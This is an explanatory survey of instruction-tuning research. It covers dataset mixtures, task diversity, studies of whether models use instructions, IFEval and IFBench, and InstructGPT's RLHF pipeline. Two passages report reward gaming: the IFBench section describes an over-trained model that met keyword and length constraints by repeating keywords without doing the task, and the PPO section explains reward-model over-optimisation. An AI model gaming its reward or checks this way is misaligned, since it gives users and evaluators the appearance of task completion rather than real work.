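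Iyer and colleagues found that the best balance of training datasets depends on the test. They used the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3. When they cut the share of Super-NaturalInstructions from 71% to 25% and raised FLAN's from 5% to 20%, the zero-shot score on held-out FLAN tasks rose from 79.2 to 88.8, but the few-shot score on reasoning tasks fell from 23.4 to 13.1. The MMLU score hardly changed. Capping the number of examples sampled from each dataset, which FLAN had set at 3,000, improved results, but a cap of 128 did almost as well as one of 4,096.

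Longpre and colleagues included worked examples in their training prompts, while Iyer and colleagues tried them and left them out of their final models. In Iyer's tests, adding examples lowered the average five-shot score from 56.0 to 51.6, even though 92.5% of the prompts were still zero-shot. The models had trouble keeping to the required output format, apparently because they had overfitted to the three line breaks between examples. Changing the separator at test time greatly reduced the problem. Longpre and colleagues may have seen no such harm because they had varied their separators, the position of the instruction and the layout of answer options. The teams' results agree on MMLU and BBH, where training with examples improved OPT's scores by 2–3%.

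### More tasks or more examples

For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, 88 contributors wrote instructions for 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages. Most tasks came from existing datasets or from intermediate steps in crowdsourcing, and some were synthetic puzzles, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. The instructions follow a simplified version of the Natural Instructions schema. The team held out twelve entire task types and also excluded from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. This left 757 English tasks for training and 119 for testing.

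The resulting model, Tk-Instruct, is an 11-billion-parameter T5 that scored 62.0 on the held-out English tasks by ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap that Mishra and colleagues had used. The untuned T5 scored 30.2, barely more than the 28.5 from copying the answer of a random example in the prompt. A T5 trained on the test tasks themselves scored 74.3, so Tk-Instruct closed about 70% of the gap between no tuning and direct training.

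The team then varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately, using the 3-billion-parameter T5. Performance on held-out tasks rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Increasing the number of examples per task stopped helping at 64. This addresses a weakness in FLAN's cluster experiment, where variety and quantity increased together. Adding tasks still adds examples here, but because extra examples alone soon stopped helping, the continuing rise must come mainly from the new tasks. More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-Large trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, close to the 48.4 scored by the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks.

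Longpre and colleagues extended the range to 1,836 tasks and tested five sizes of T5. They included the held-in tasks in every run to measure whether new tasks interfered with old ones. Scores on held-in tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. MMLU scores rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and all sizes except the smallest did best with the full set. Iyer and colleagues, who went from 16 to 1,024 tasks, likewise saw the largest gains on tasks outside the training set, but no change on those within it. When they added whole categories instead, zero-shot scores improved while few-shot scores tended to fall. They began with the largest categories, so the smallest run in that experiment already had 673 tasks, which left little room for improvement.

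A log-linear trend also implies diminishing returns. Going from 900 tasks to 1,800 adds only about as much as going from 100 to 200 did.

Some tasks are also more useful than others. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5-XL on one collection at a time, the 62 datasets of the original FLAN produced a zero-shot MMLU score of 41.4, while Super-NaturalInstructions, with over 1,500 tasks, produced 35.6. The number of tasks was therefore not decisive. Longpre and colleagues warn that performance may plateau when too many tasks come from one source, and that further gains shouldn't be expected beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to diversity and quality.

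One likely reason for the weak result is that Super-NaturalInstructions presents every task in the same rigid layout. Tk-Instruct shows how much a uniform format can matter. It was trained on prompts with exactly two examples, and when Iyer and colleagues retested it on three held-out categories, it scored 65.3 with two examples, 58.4 with five and 46.1 with none. The 175-billion-parameter version of OPT-IML, a tuned version of OPT trained on a mixture of formats, stayed between 51.5 and 53.6 across the same settings.

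### How new MMLU and BBH are

MMLU is a weaker test of generalisation than FLAN's held-out clusters. Longpre and colleagues removed only the MMLU questions from the training data, some of which had been part of Super-NaturalInstructions. They kept ARC and a set of middle-school science exams, which are also multiple-choice questions about school subjects. These are held-in tasks, so even the smallest run in the scaling experiment was trained on them.

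Iyer and colleagues distinguish three levels of novelty: fully held-out tasks, whose whole category is absent from training; new tasks from a trained category; and new examples of a training task. They place MMLU at the middle level. The rise in MMLU scores with more training tasks is therefore evidence of generalisation to new exams in a familiar format. BBH is more varied and was chosen for difficulty, but Longpre and colleagues do not report removing similar types of task from training before evaluating on it.

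Results on held-out task categories, as well as on MMLU, support the claim that more tasks help. The curve for *Super-NaturalInstructions* comes from twelve categories kept entirely out of training. In the experiments on OPT, some of the largest gains were in two fully held-out categories, cause and effect (zero-shot) and word analogies (few-shot). These results are better evidence for cross-task generalisation than Flan-T5's MMLU scores, which are higher and better known.

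### Why small models gained this time

Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. But Flan-T5, with 3 billion parameters, scores 52.4 on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, while the untuned T5 with 11 billion scores 25.9, about what guessing among four answers yields. Iyer and colleagues collected such MMLU scores for several models, along with BBH scores from prompts with three examples. They took the T5 and PaLM scores from Chung and colleagues.

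| Base model | Parameters | MMLU before and after tuning | BBH before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 25.9 → 29.5 | 27.9 → 26.5 |
| OPT | 30 billion | 26.1 → 43.2 | 28.4 → 30.9 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 34.2 → 47.1 | 30.2 → 35.7 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 25.9 → 54.9 | 29.5 → 45.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1 → 59.6 | 37.4 → 47.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 71.3 → 73.5 | 49.1 → 57.9 |

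Model size does not determine how much a model gains from instruction tuning. T5 improved by 29 points on MMLU, while the largest PaLM improved by only 2, partly because it could already answer most of the questions.

In the scaling experiment, every T5 model except the smallest was still improving on MMLU when it had trained on all 1,836 tasks. This does not fit Wei and colleagues' explanation that about 40 tasks use up a small model's capacity.

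T5-XL reached 41.4 on zero-shot MMLU, well above chance, after training on the 2021 FLAN data alone. The old data evidently helped a small model when that model was T5, which suggests that the base model matters, not just the better mixture. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, as Sanh and colleagues had pointed out, and it has a separate encoder that reads the input before a decoder writes the answer. LaMDA-PT and OPT have neither feature. Small models without them can still gain, since tuning raised the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT's zero-shot MMLU score from 23.5 to 34.9, although its BBH score slipped. Different tests may also explain part of the discrepancy, because Wei and colleagues measured the harm on FLAN's own clusters, not on MMLU. None of these teams ran the direct experiment, which would be to train the small versions of LaMDA-PT on Flan 2022 and repeat the original test.

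The gap between Flan-T5 and OPT-IML is also unexplained. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 beats the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML on both benchmarks, although Longpre and colleagues estimate that their own collection includes 94% of OPT-IML's tasks. They suspect that the templates and the mix of prompt formats explain the gap, but concede that they ran no experiments to test this specifically. Iyer and colleagues had removed templates that invert a task, because these made it harder to assign tasks to categories, and this may also have contributed. Iyer and colleagues themselves point to differences in architecture and pretraining. T5 was trained on a trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion.

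Flan 2022 also made T5 a better starting point for training on a single task. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 separately on each of five held-out tasks, including medical entailment and questions about biomedical research. Flan-T5 learned faster and reached higher scores.

### What later studies have found

Research since 2025 mostly supports the preference for variety over quantity. *DIVE* (2026) tested it on models that use software tools. Increasing the data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples of one kind of task did not close the gap on unfamiliar tasks and widened it on most benchmarks, while adding variety worked better. Two studies of reinforcement learning also favour variety, though the first gives weaker evidence. In *Forge* (2026), training on ten tasks scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tests and training on three scored 53.0, even though each of the ten had 3.3 times less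 data. The difference of 0.6 points is small, although the paper calls the result "striking". *Vero* (2026) trained models on images. With the total fixed at 100,000 examples, training on one category often damaged performance on others, and mixing the categories removed the damage.

Experiments on very small models help show when task variety improves generalisation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that increasing the variety of training tasks moves a model from memorising them to learning a general solution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), generalisation depended jointly on the number of tasks and the range they covered. Models trained on a narrow range did poorly outside it, and models trained on too few tasks across a wide range also failed to generalise. This fits Longpre and colleagues' warning about adding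 tasks from a single source.

Variety can also fail to produce useful generalisation. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trained small models to predict properties of permutations (reorderings of a list). Going from one training property to sixteen raised accuracy on unseen properties from 12% to 17%, still far below the 33% from always giving the most common answer. Large language models start with much more knowledge, so the result does not carry over to them directly, but variety alone may not be enough for them either.

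There is also some evidence that varying the wording of instructions helps. Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from using ten templates per dataset instead of one. But *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that training with varied prompts made models perform much better when instructions were worded in new ways. It tested this on two games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the arithmetic game General Points. Each of these models was trained on a single game, whereas FLAN was trained on dozens of datasets, whose instructions already differed.

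*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing a subset from 5.8 million examples, mostly FLAN data and newer models' answers to FLAN prompts. The best method represents each example as a vector computed by the language model and picks those closest to a few samples of the target tasks. A model trained on 326,000 examples chosen this way, about 6% of the pool, had the same average score across seven benchmarks as a model trained on the whole pool. A model trained on over a million chosen examples scored higher than both. Most of the other methods did worse than random selection.

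Selection does better in smaller experiments. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat those trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. *LASER* (2025) and *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) also report gains from selection. But *LASER* acknowledges that selection methods have often been brittle, and its own method gave no significant gain when the source data was strongly skewed. These results agree with the early finding that a model needs only a modest number of examples per task, but how to choose those examples remains unsettled.

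Balancing the sources in the training mixture has had mixed results. When Ivison and colleagues drew random examples equally from every source instead of in proportion to its size, the average score of a Llama 2 model rose from 44.5 to 47.5. Its score on open-ended chat rose from 33.9 to 43.2, but its score on questions in various languages (TydiQA) fell from 55.3 to 50.7. With a newer pool of data and Llama 3.1, the two methods had nearly equal average scores of 74.6 and 74.7.

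Their best method normally selects using samples that resemble the test, which limits what its results show about new tasks. They therefore also tried selecting with samples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts unrelated to most of the benchmarks. On the first pool this worked nearly as well, averaging 50.4 against 50.9, and they conclude that a good set of samples can generalise to unseen tasks. But on the second pool it averaged 67.3, more than seven points below random choice.

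Far more instructions are now available for training. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses about 18 million templates to turn pretraining documents into instructions with answers. The number of distinct templates used grows roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so doubling the documents increases the number of templates by only about 18%. Even at this scale, new kinds of instruction are much harder to obtain than new examples.

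## Do the models use the instructions or mostly learn answer formats?

Models do both, and the balance depends on the task. When a task has a short list of permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", much of the measured gain from instruction tuning comes from learning to answer from the list. A request for a recipe or a biography is the only clue to what the answer should contain, and models clearly use it. They seem to acquire most of their ability to follow such requests in pretraining.

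The sceptical explanation of the FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct results is that tuning teaches a model which outputs count as answers and what style to use, while the ability to find the right answer comes from pretraining. Researchers can test this by altering the instructions.

| Change to the instruction | Prediction if models use its meaning | Prediction if tuning teaches answer formats |
|---|---|---|
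| Remove it | Scores fall | Scores fall only where the model no longer knows the permitted answers |
| Shorten it to a list of permitted answers | Scores fall | Scores stay the same |
| Replace it with a false one | Scores fall, because the model does the wrong task | Scores stay the same if the permitted answers do |

These predictions differ only if nothing else in the prompt reveals the task. Worked examples and the layout of the input can both reveal it.

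### Misleading prompts

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompt templates for RTE, the two-way entailment dataset. Some described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Moderately misleading templates asked for a related task, such as spotting a paraphrase, and extremely misleading ones asked for something unrelated, such as whether the text was sports news. Others inserted an irrelevant sentence or contained no instruction. For every template, the model's answer was whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability.

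Without worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did better with proper templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, but not better than with moderately misleading ones. Only T0++, a model of the same size trained on more datasets, did significantly better with proper templates than with every other kind. But even T0++ scored 78% on RTE when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper template. All the text in RTE is grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would always have answered yes and scored 52.7%.

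A score of 78% also shows that T0++ had learned more than an answer format, since guessing between two answers yields about 50%. It could judge entailment, and apparently did so whatever instruction the template contained. Two statements followed by a choice of "yes" or "no" may have been enough to suggest the task.

The other models, including GPT-3, were barely better than chance without examples. Webson and Pavlick therefore trained the smaller ones on 4 to 256 labelled examples and put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt. Irrelevant templates then worked as well as proper ones for every model. This is weaker evidence, because labelled examples can teach the task by themselves.

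The answer words mattered more than the template. For ALBERT, a small model trained on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points. The smaller T0 learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct template that used "cat" for entailment and "dog" for non-entailment.

### Simplified and wrong definitions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions in both training and testing. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose prompts combine a task definition with worked examples. In the simplified version, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of the permitted labels and removed the definitions of other tasks. Models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as models with full definitions.

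They also trained models on worked examples with wrong answers in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, these models scored almost the same as models trained on correct examples. With 200 items, the models trained on correct examples scored slightly better. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower scores, so the tuned models were using the examples in their prompts.

Most of the accuracy gain on classification tasks could come from learning the answer format. Training on one item per task raised the share of outputs that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. It also raised accuracy from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% expected from choosing a permitted label at random. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so about 9 points of the 39-point gain are beyond what guessing would achieve.

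Poor formatting can also hide ability. T0 scored 34.0% on the same tasks, below random guessing, because a third of its outputs were not among the permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, it scored 51.3%.

### How far the findings conflict

Differences between tasks explain most of the apparent disagreement between these results and the ablations by Wei and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues, in which instructions improved performance on held-out tasks. In Natural Instructions, definitions helped mainly with classification, and Kung and Peng's simplified definitions kept the list of permitted labels, which is the part that matters for classification. Wei and colleagues found no sign that instructions helped with entailment, the task that Webson and Pavlick used.

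Instructions helped most clearly in FLAN on tasks without a short list of possible answers, such as translation. Kung and Peng found that performance on such open-ended tasks fell little when they removed the task definitions, but their prompts still contained two worked examples. FLAN's prompts contained none, so the instruction had to identify the task.

Their experiment with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 52,000 varied instructions, also supports this reading. Removing the definitions from its test prompts lowered its score on generation tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, even with one worked example left in. Its classification score fell only from 45.1 to 41.7 when the definitions listed just the labels. Part of the drop on generation tasks may come from the unfamiliar prompt format, because a LLaMA model trained on the simplified prompts lost only 3 points.

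Model size and training data also matter. The larger T0 was more sensitive to the meaning of its prompts than the smaller one, and T0++, which was trained on more datasets, was more sensitive still. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 performed similarly with proper and irrelevant templates, though it had 16 examples to learn from. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger ones.

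### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known statement of the idea that ability comes from pretraining. Under its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment.

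LIMA is a version of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts and answers. Of these, 750 came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 200 were written by the researchers, and 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts were varied, but the answers had a consistent style. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

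Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model support the emphasis on quality and variety. Training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. In a separate test of conversation, adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

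This is good evidence that a strong pretrained model needs few examples to become a decent assistant, but only indirect evidence about what the model learns from them. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such studies show that superficial methods work "to a certain degree" but don't measure how superficial alignment is. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague to test. It also separates three arguments for the hypothesis: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough without any training. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

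### Training on answers alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and deleted the instructions from LIMA's training data. In the notation used earlier for supervised fine-tuning, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{response}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

with the instruction $I$ and input $x$ gone. The model sees good answers but never learns which request each one belongs to.

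A language model then compared answers to new instructions from a model trained on answers alone with those from an ordinarily tuned model, correcting for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons after training on answers alone and 2.4% with no tuning. Some training answers begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the instruction, but removing these restatements hardly changed the result for a second model, OLMo-7B.

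The pretrained models could already match answers to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gave the right answer $y$ a higher probability than $y'$, an answer to some other instruction:

$$p_\theta(y \mid I) > p_\theta(y' \mid I).$$

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the untuned Llama-2 and 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. The likely explanation is that an untuned model gives even more probability to text that isn't an answer, such as a further question. Training on answers makes answers more probable, and the instruction then determines which one the model produces. So tuning appears to teach mostly what an answer looks like, as the sceptics argue, but the model still appears to use the instruction.

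Even training on answers of the wrong kind can produce this effect. Llama-2 models trained only on poems or only on maths problems won 22.9% and 23.7% of comparisons, respectively, and wrote ordinary prose when asked for it. A model trained on chess games did not improve and answered almost everything with chess.

Hewitt and colleagues also got a similar result with no training, by multiplying the model's probabilities by those of a small hand-written program:

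$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid c)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid c)}{Z(c)}.$$

Here $w$ is the next token, $c$ is the text so far, and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the rules give 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to 27% and 73%. The program's three rules make stopping more likely as the answer grows, raise or lower the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and penalise repetition. None of the rules uses the content of the instruction, yet the combined model won 24.4% of comparisons. It was still much worse than an instruction-tuned model, and the researchers had adjusted the rules by hand on other test prompts.

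### Instructions in the pretraining data

All these comparisons assume that the "untuned" model has had no instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues warn that this assumption is becoming less safe, because developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. If a base model has already trained on requests and answers, comparing it with a tuned version understates the benefit of tuning. LIMA's 1,000 examples, or a set of answers with no questions, may also look sufficient only because the model had already trained on many instructions.

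Llama-2's developers may have deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, which could explain why training on answers alone worked. But OLMo-7B's developers had not intentionally included such data, and training it on answers alone gave a win rate of 43.7%, nearly the same as for Llama-2. Deliberate inclusion is therefore an unlikely explanation. Both models could still have learned from instructions that occur naturally on the web, for instance on the forums and how-to sites that supplied most of LIMA's examples. The superficial alignment hypothesis counts learning from such pages as part of pretraining, but this learning makes the line between pretraining and instruction tuning less clear.

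### Constraints that a program can check

A judge may prefer a fluent answer that misses part of the request. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model uses the exact wording by adding requirements that a program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, such as writing at least a given number of words, using a keyword several times or avoiding commas. Under the strict score, the unedited answer must pass the check. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes bold or italic markers, the first line or the last line. GPT-4 met every requirement in 76.9% of prompts by the strict measure.

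Models trained on small datasets do less well on IFEval than LIMA's results might suggest. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that selected subsets that had improved results on other benchmarks did worse than the full dataset on IFEval. The paper concludes that precise instruction following depends more on broad coverage than on the quality of individual examples.

Developers can also train directly on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and models with as few as 2 billion parameters now score above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. One requires an answer to have two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The team attributes the gap to overfitting on the old constraints, but they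 also chose the new ones to be challenging, so some of the gap must reflect difficulty.

Their training experiments give more direct evidence of overfitting. They used reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model for meeting constraints. Models trained on one range of numbers, such as "at most" 20 to 40 sentences, did worse when the test asked for 1 to 20 than models whose training covered the test range. A model that had fully learned the meaning of "at most" should have handled both ranges. Training on a wider variety of constraints improved generalisation. After training on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of them in IFBench, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench.

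Scores have since risen a good deal, though unevenly. Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, published these results in May 2026:

| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

Artificial Analysis' undated *IFBench Benchmark* page ranks Grok 4.3, at its medium setting, first with 83.3%. These rankings do not track general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index when Ai2 published its figures. IFBench scores cluster by developer, which suggests that they depend heavily on what each company trains for.

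Checkable constraints also cover only part of what people ask for. *LIFT* (2026) notes that other benchmarks use checklists to capture richer requirements, including what an answer must say. InFoBench, for example, breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against the conventions a model learned in training, so following the request and repeating a familiar format lead to different answers.

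A model can satisfy the constraints without doing the task. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords and a minimum length. The over-trained model only repeated the keywords. Training also lowered their Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward model that scored the whole answer raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but the IFBench score then reached only 30.

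## How did InstructGPT train a model towards what users intend?

Ouyang and colleagues relied on about 40 contractors to judge whether an answer gave the user what they wanted, because a program cannot check this the way it can check for commas. The contractors wrote answers that served as targets for supervised fine-tuning, and their rankings of answers trained the reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model therefore learned users' intentions only as the contractors understood them.

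### Prompts and contractors

OpenAI first needed prompts that read like instructions. Customers rarely sent these to the original GPT-3, so the contractors wrote them. Some prompts described any task the contractor could think of, some gave an instruction with several worked examples, and others were based on uses that people had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's models. Most later prompts came from customers who used the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, to test early versions of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that it might train on what they typed. It didn't use data from customers who had built the models into their own products.

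The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 per user, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. After the split by customer, which used user IDs, the training prompts went into three sets:

| Training set | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
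| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but these prompts were less varied than that share suggests, because the team made several training items from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples. The answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers'. Customers' requests influenced the model mainly through the rankings and the reinforcement learning.

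Text generation made up nearly half of the customers' prompts in the reward-model set, followed by open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). About a quarter of the reward-model prompts contained an explicit constraint, such as a length limit. More than 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. In the test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers compared the candidates' judgements with their own. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the data also reflects the researchers' preferences. Contractors agreed with one another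 on about 73% of comparisons, but most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost.

### Learning from demonstrations

The first training step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the contractors' answers. The team made 16 passes through this data, although the loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one, which is normally a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop. Further passes kept raising both the reward model's scores and human ratings, so the team chose its final SFT model by reward score. A plausible explanation for the mismatch is that the loss measures how well a model predicts one contractor's exact words, when many other answers would have been just as good.

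Reinforcement learning started from a separate model, which was trained for only two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

### Learning from rankings

For each prompt in the second step, a contractor saw between four and nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them, with ties allowed. Most answers came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

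The reward model is a GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Write $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the number it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The difference between two answers' rewards determines the predicted probability that a contractor prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

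If the contractor did prefer $y_w$, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1 point more than the other. The predicted probability is then 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. With equal rewards, the probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.693. If the reward model favours the wrong answer by 1 point, the loss rises to 1.313. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs from a ranking of $K$ answers:

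$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of human comparisons. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties.

Pairs from one ranking are correlated because each of the $K$ answers appears in $K - 1$ of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the same answer could influence up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, since the model processed each answer once instead of once per pair.

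Adding the same number to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The team shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

Ouyang and colleagues used this reward model for language models of all three sizes they trained (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but their training was unstable and they needed far more computation to run. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were in their training data, about as often as two contractors agreed. They predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors left out of training.

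### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the third step, the language model answered random customer prompts, and the reward model scored each answer without human review. Training repeated this 256,000 times on about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt.

The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which "policy" means the language model being trained. A second network, the value function, has 6 billion parameters and estimates the expected reward. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable when the answer scores above this estimate and less probable when it scores below. PPO also limits each update by removing any benefit from moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction on the same batch.

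A policy trained only to maximise the reward would have two problems, so the full objective has two more terms:

$$E_{(x, y) \sim D_{\pi_\phi}}\!\left[r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the policy, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from, and $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is GPT-3's pretraining text. The team set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8.

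The term with $\beta$ penalises the policy for moving away from the SFT model. The logarithm in it, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimisation of the reward model. The reward model's training data came mostly from SFT models, so its scores are less reliable for very different text, and a policy trained to maximise those scores may produce answers that score highly only because of the reward model's errors.

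For example, suppose each of an answer's 100 tokens is 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model. The logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is 40.5, so the penalty is 0.81 when $\beta$ is 0.02. To score better on the objective than an answer with no penalty, this answer needs a reward more than 0.81 higher. A gap of 0.81 corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that a contractor would prefer it. Human ratings were best with $\beta$ at around 0.01 to 0.02, and were poor both with no penalty and with $\beta$ at 2.

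The term with $\gamma$ is the pretraining objective again, included to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. Without it, the models got worse at several public benchmarks, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 35.3 with worked examples in the prompt. PPO alone lowered this to 27.8, and adding the pretraining term raised it to 33.3. The version with this term is called PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" in the paper normally refers to this version.

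A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining text. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team measured the penalty from the original GPT-3 and raised its coefficient, $\beta$, to a hundred times the usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. Setting $\gamma$, the weight on pretraining text, to 20 or more restored both scores. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range of material. The team warns that pretraining text may also reinforce undesirable behaviour that it contains.

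Training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and training PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. These figures don't include the contractors' work.

### Different priorities in training and evaluation

A helpful answer can also be harmful, so OpenAI told contractors which quality to put first. When labelling training data, they were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. They could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as therapy or loan applications.

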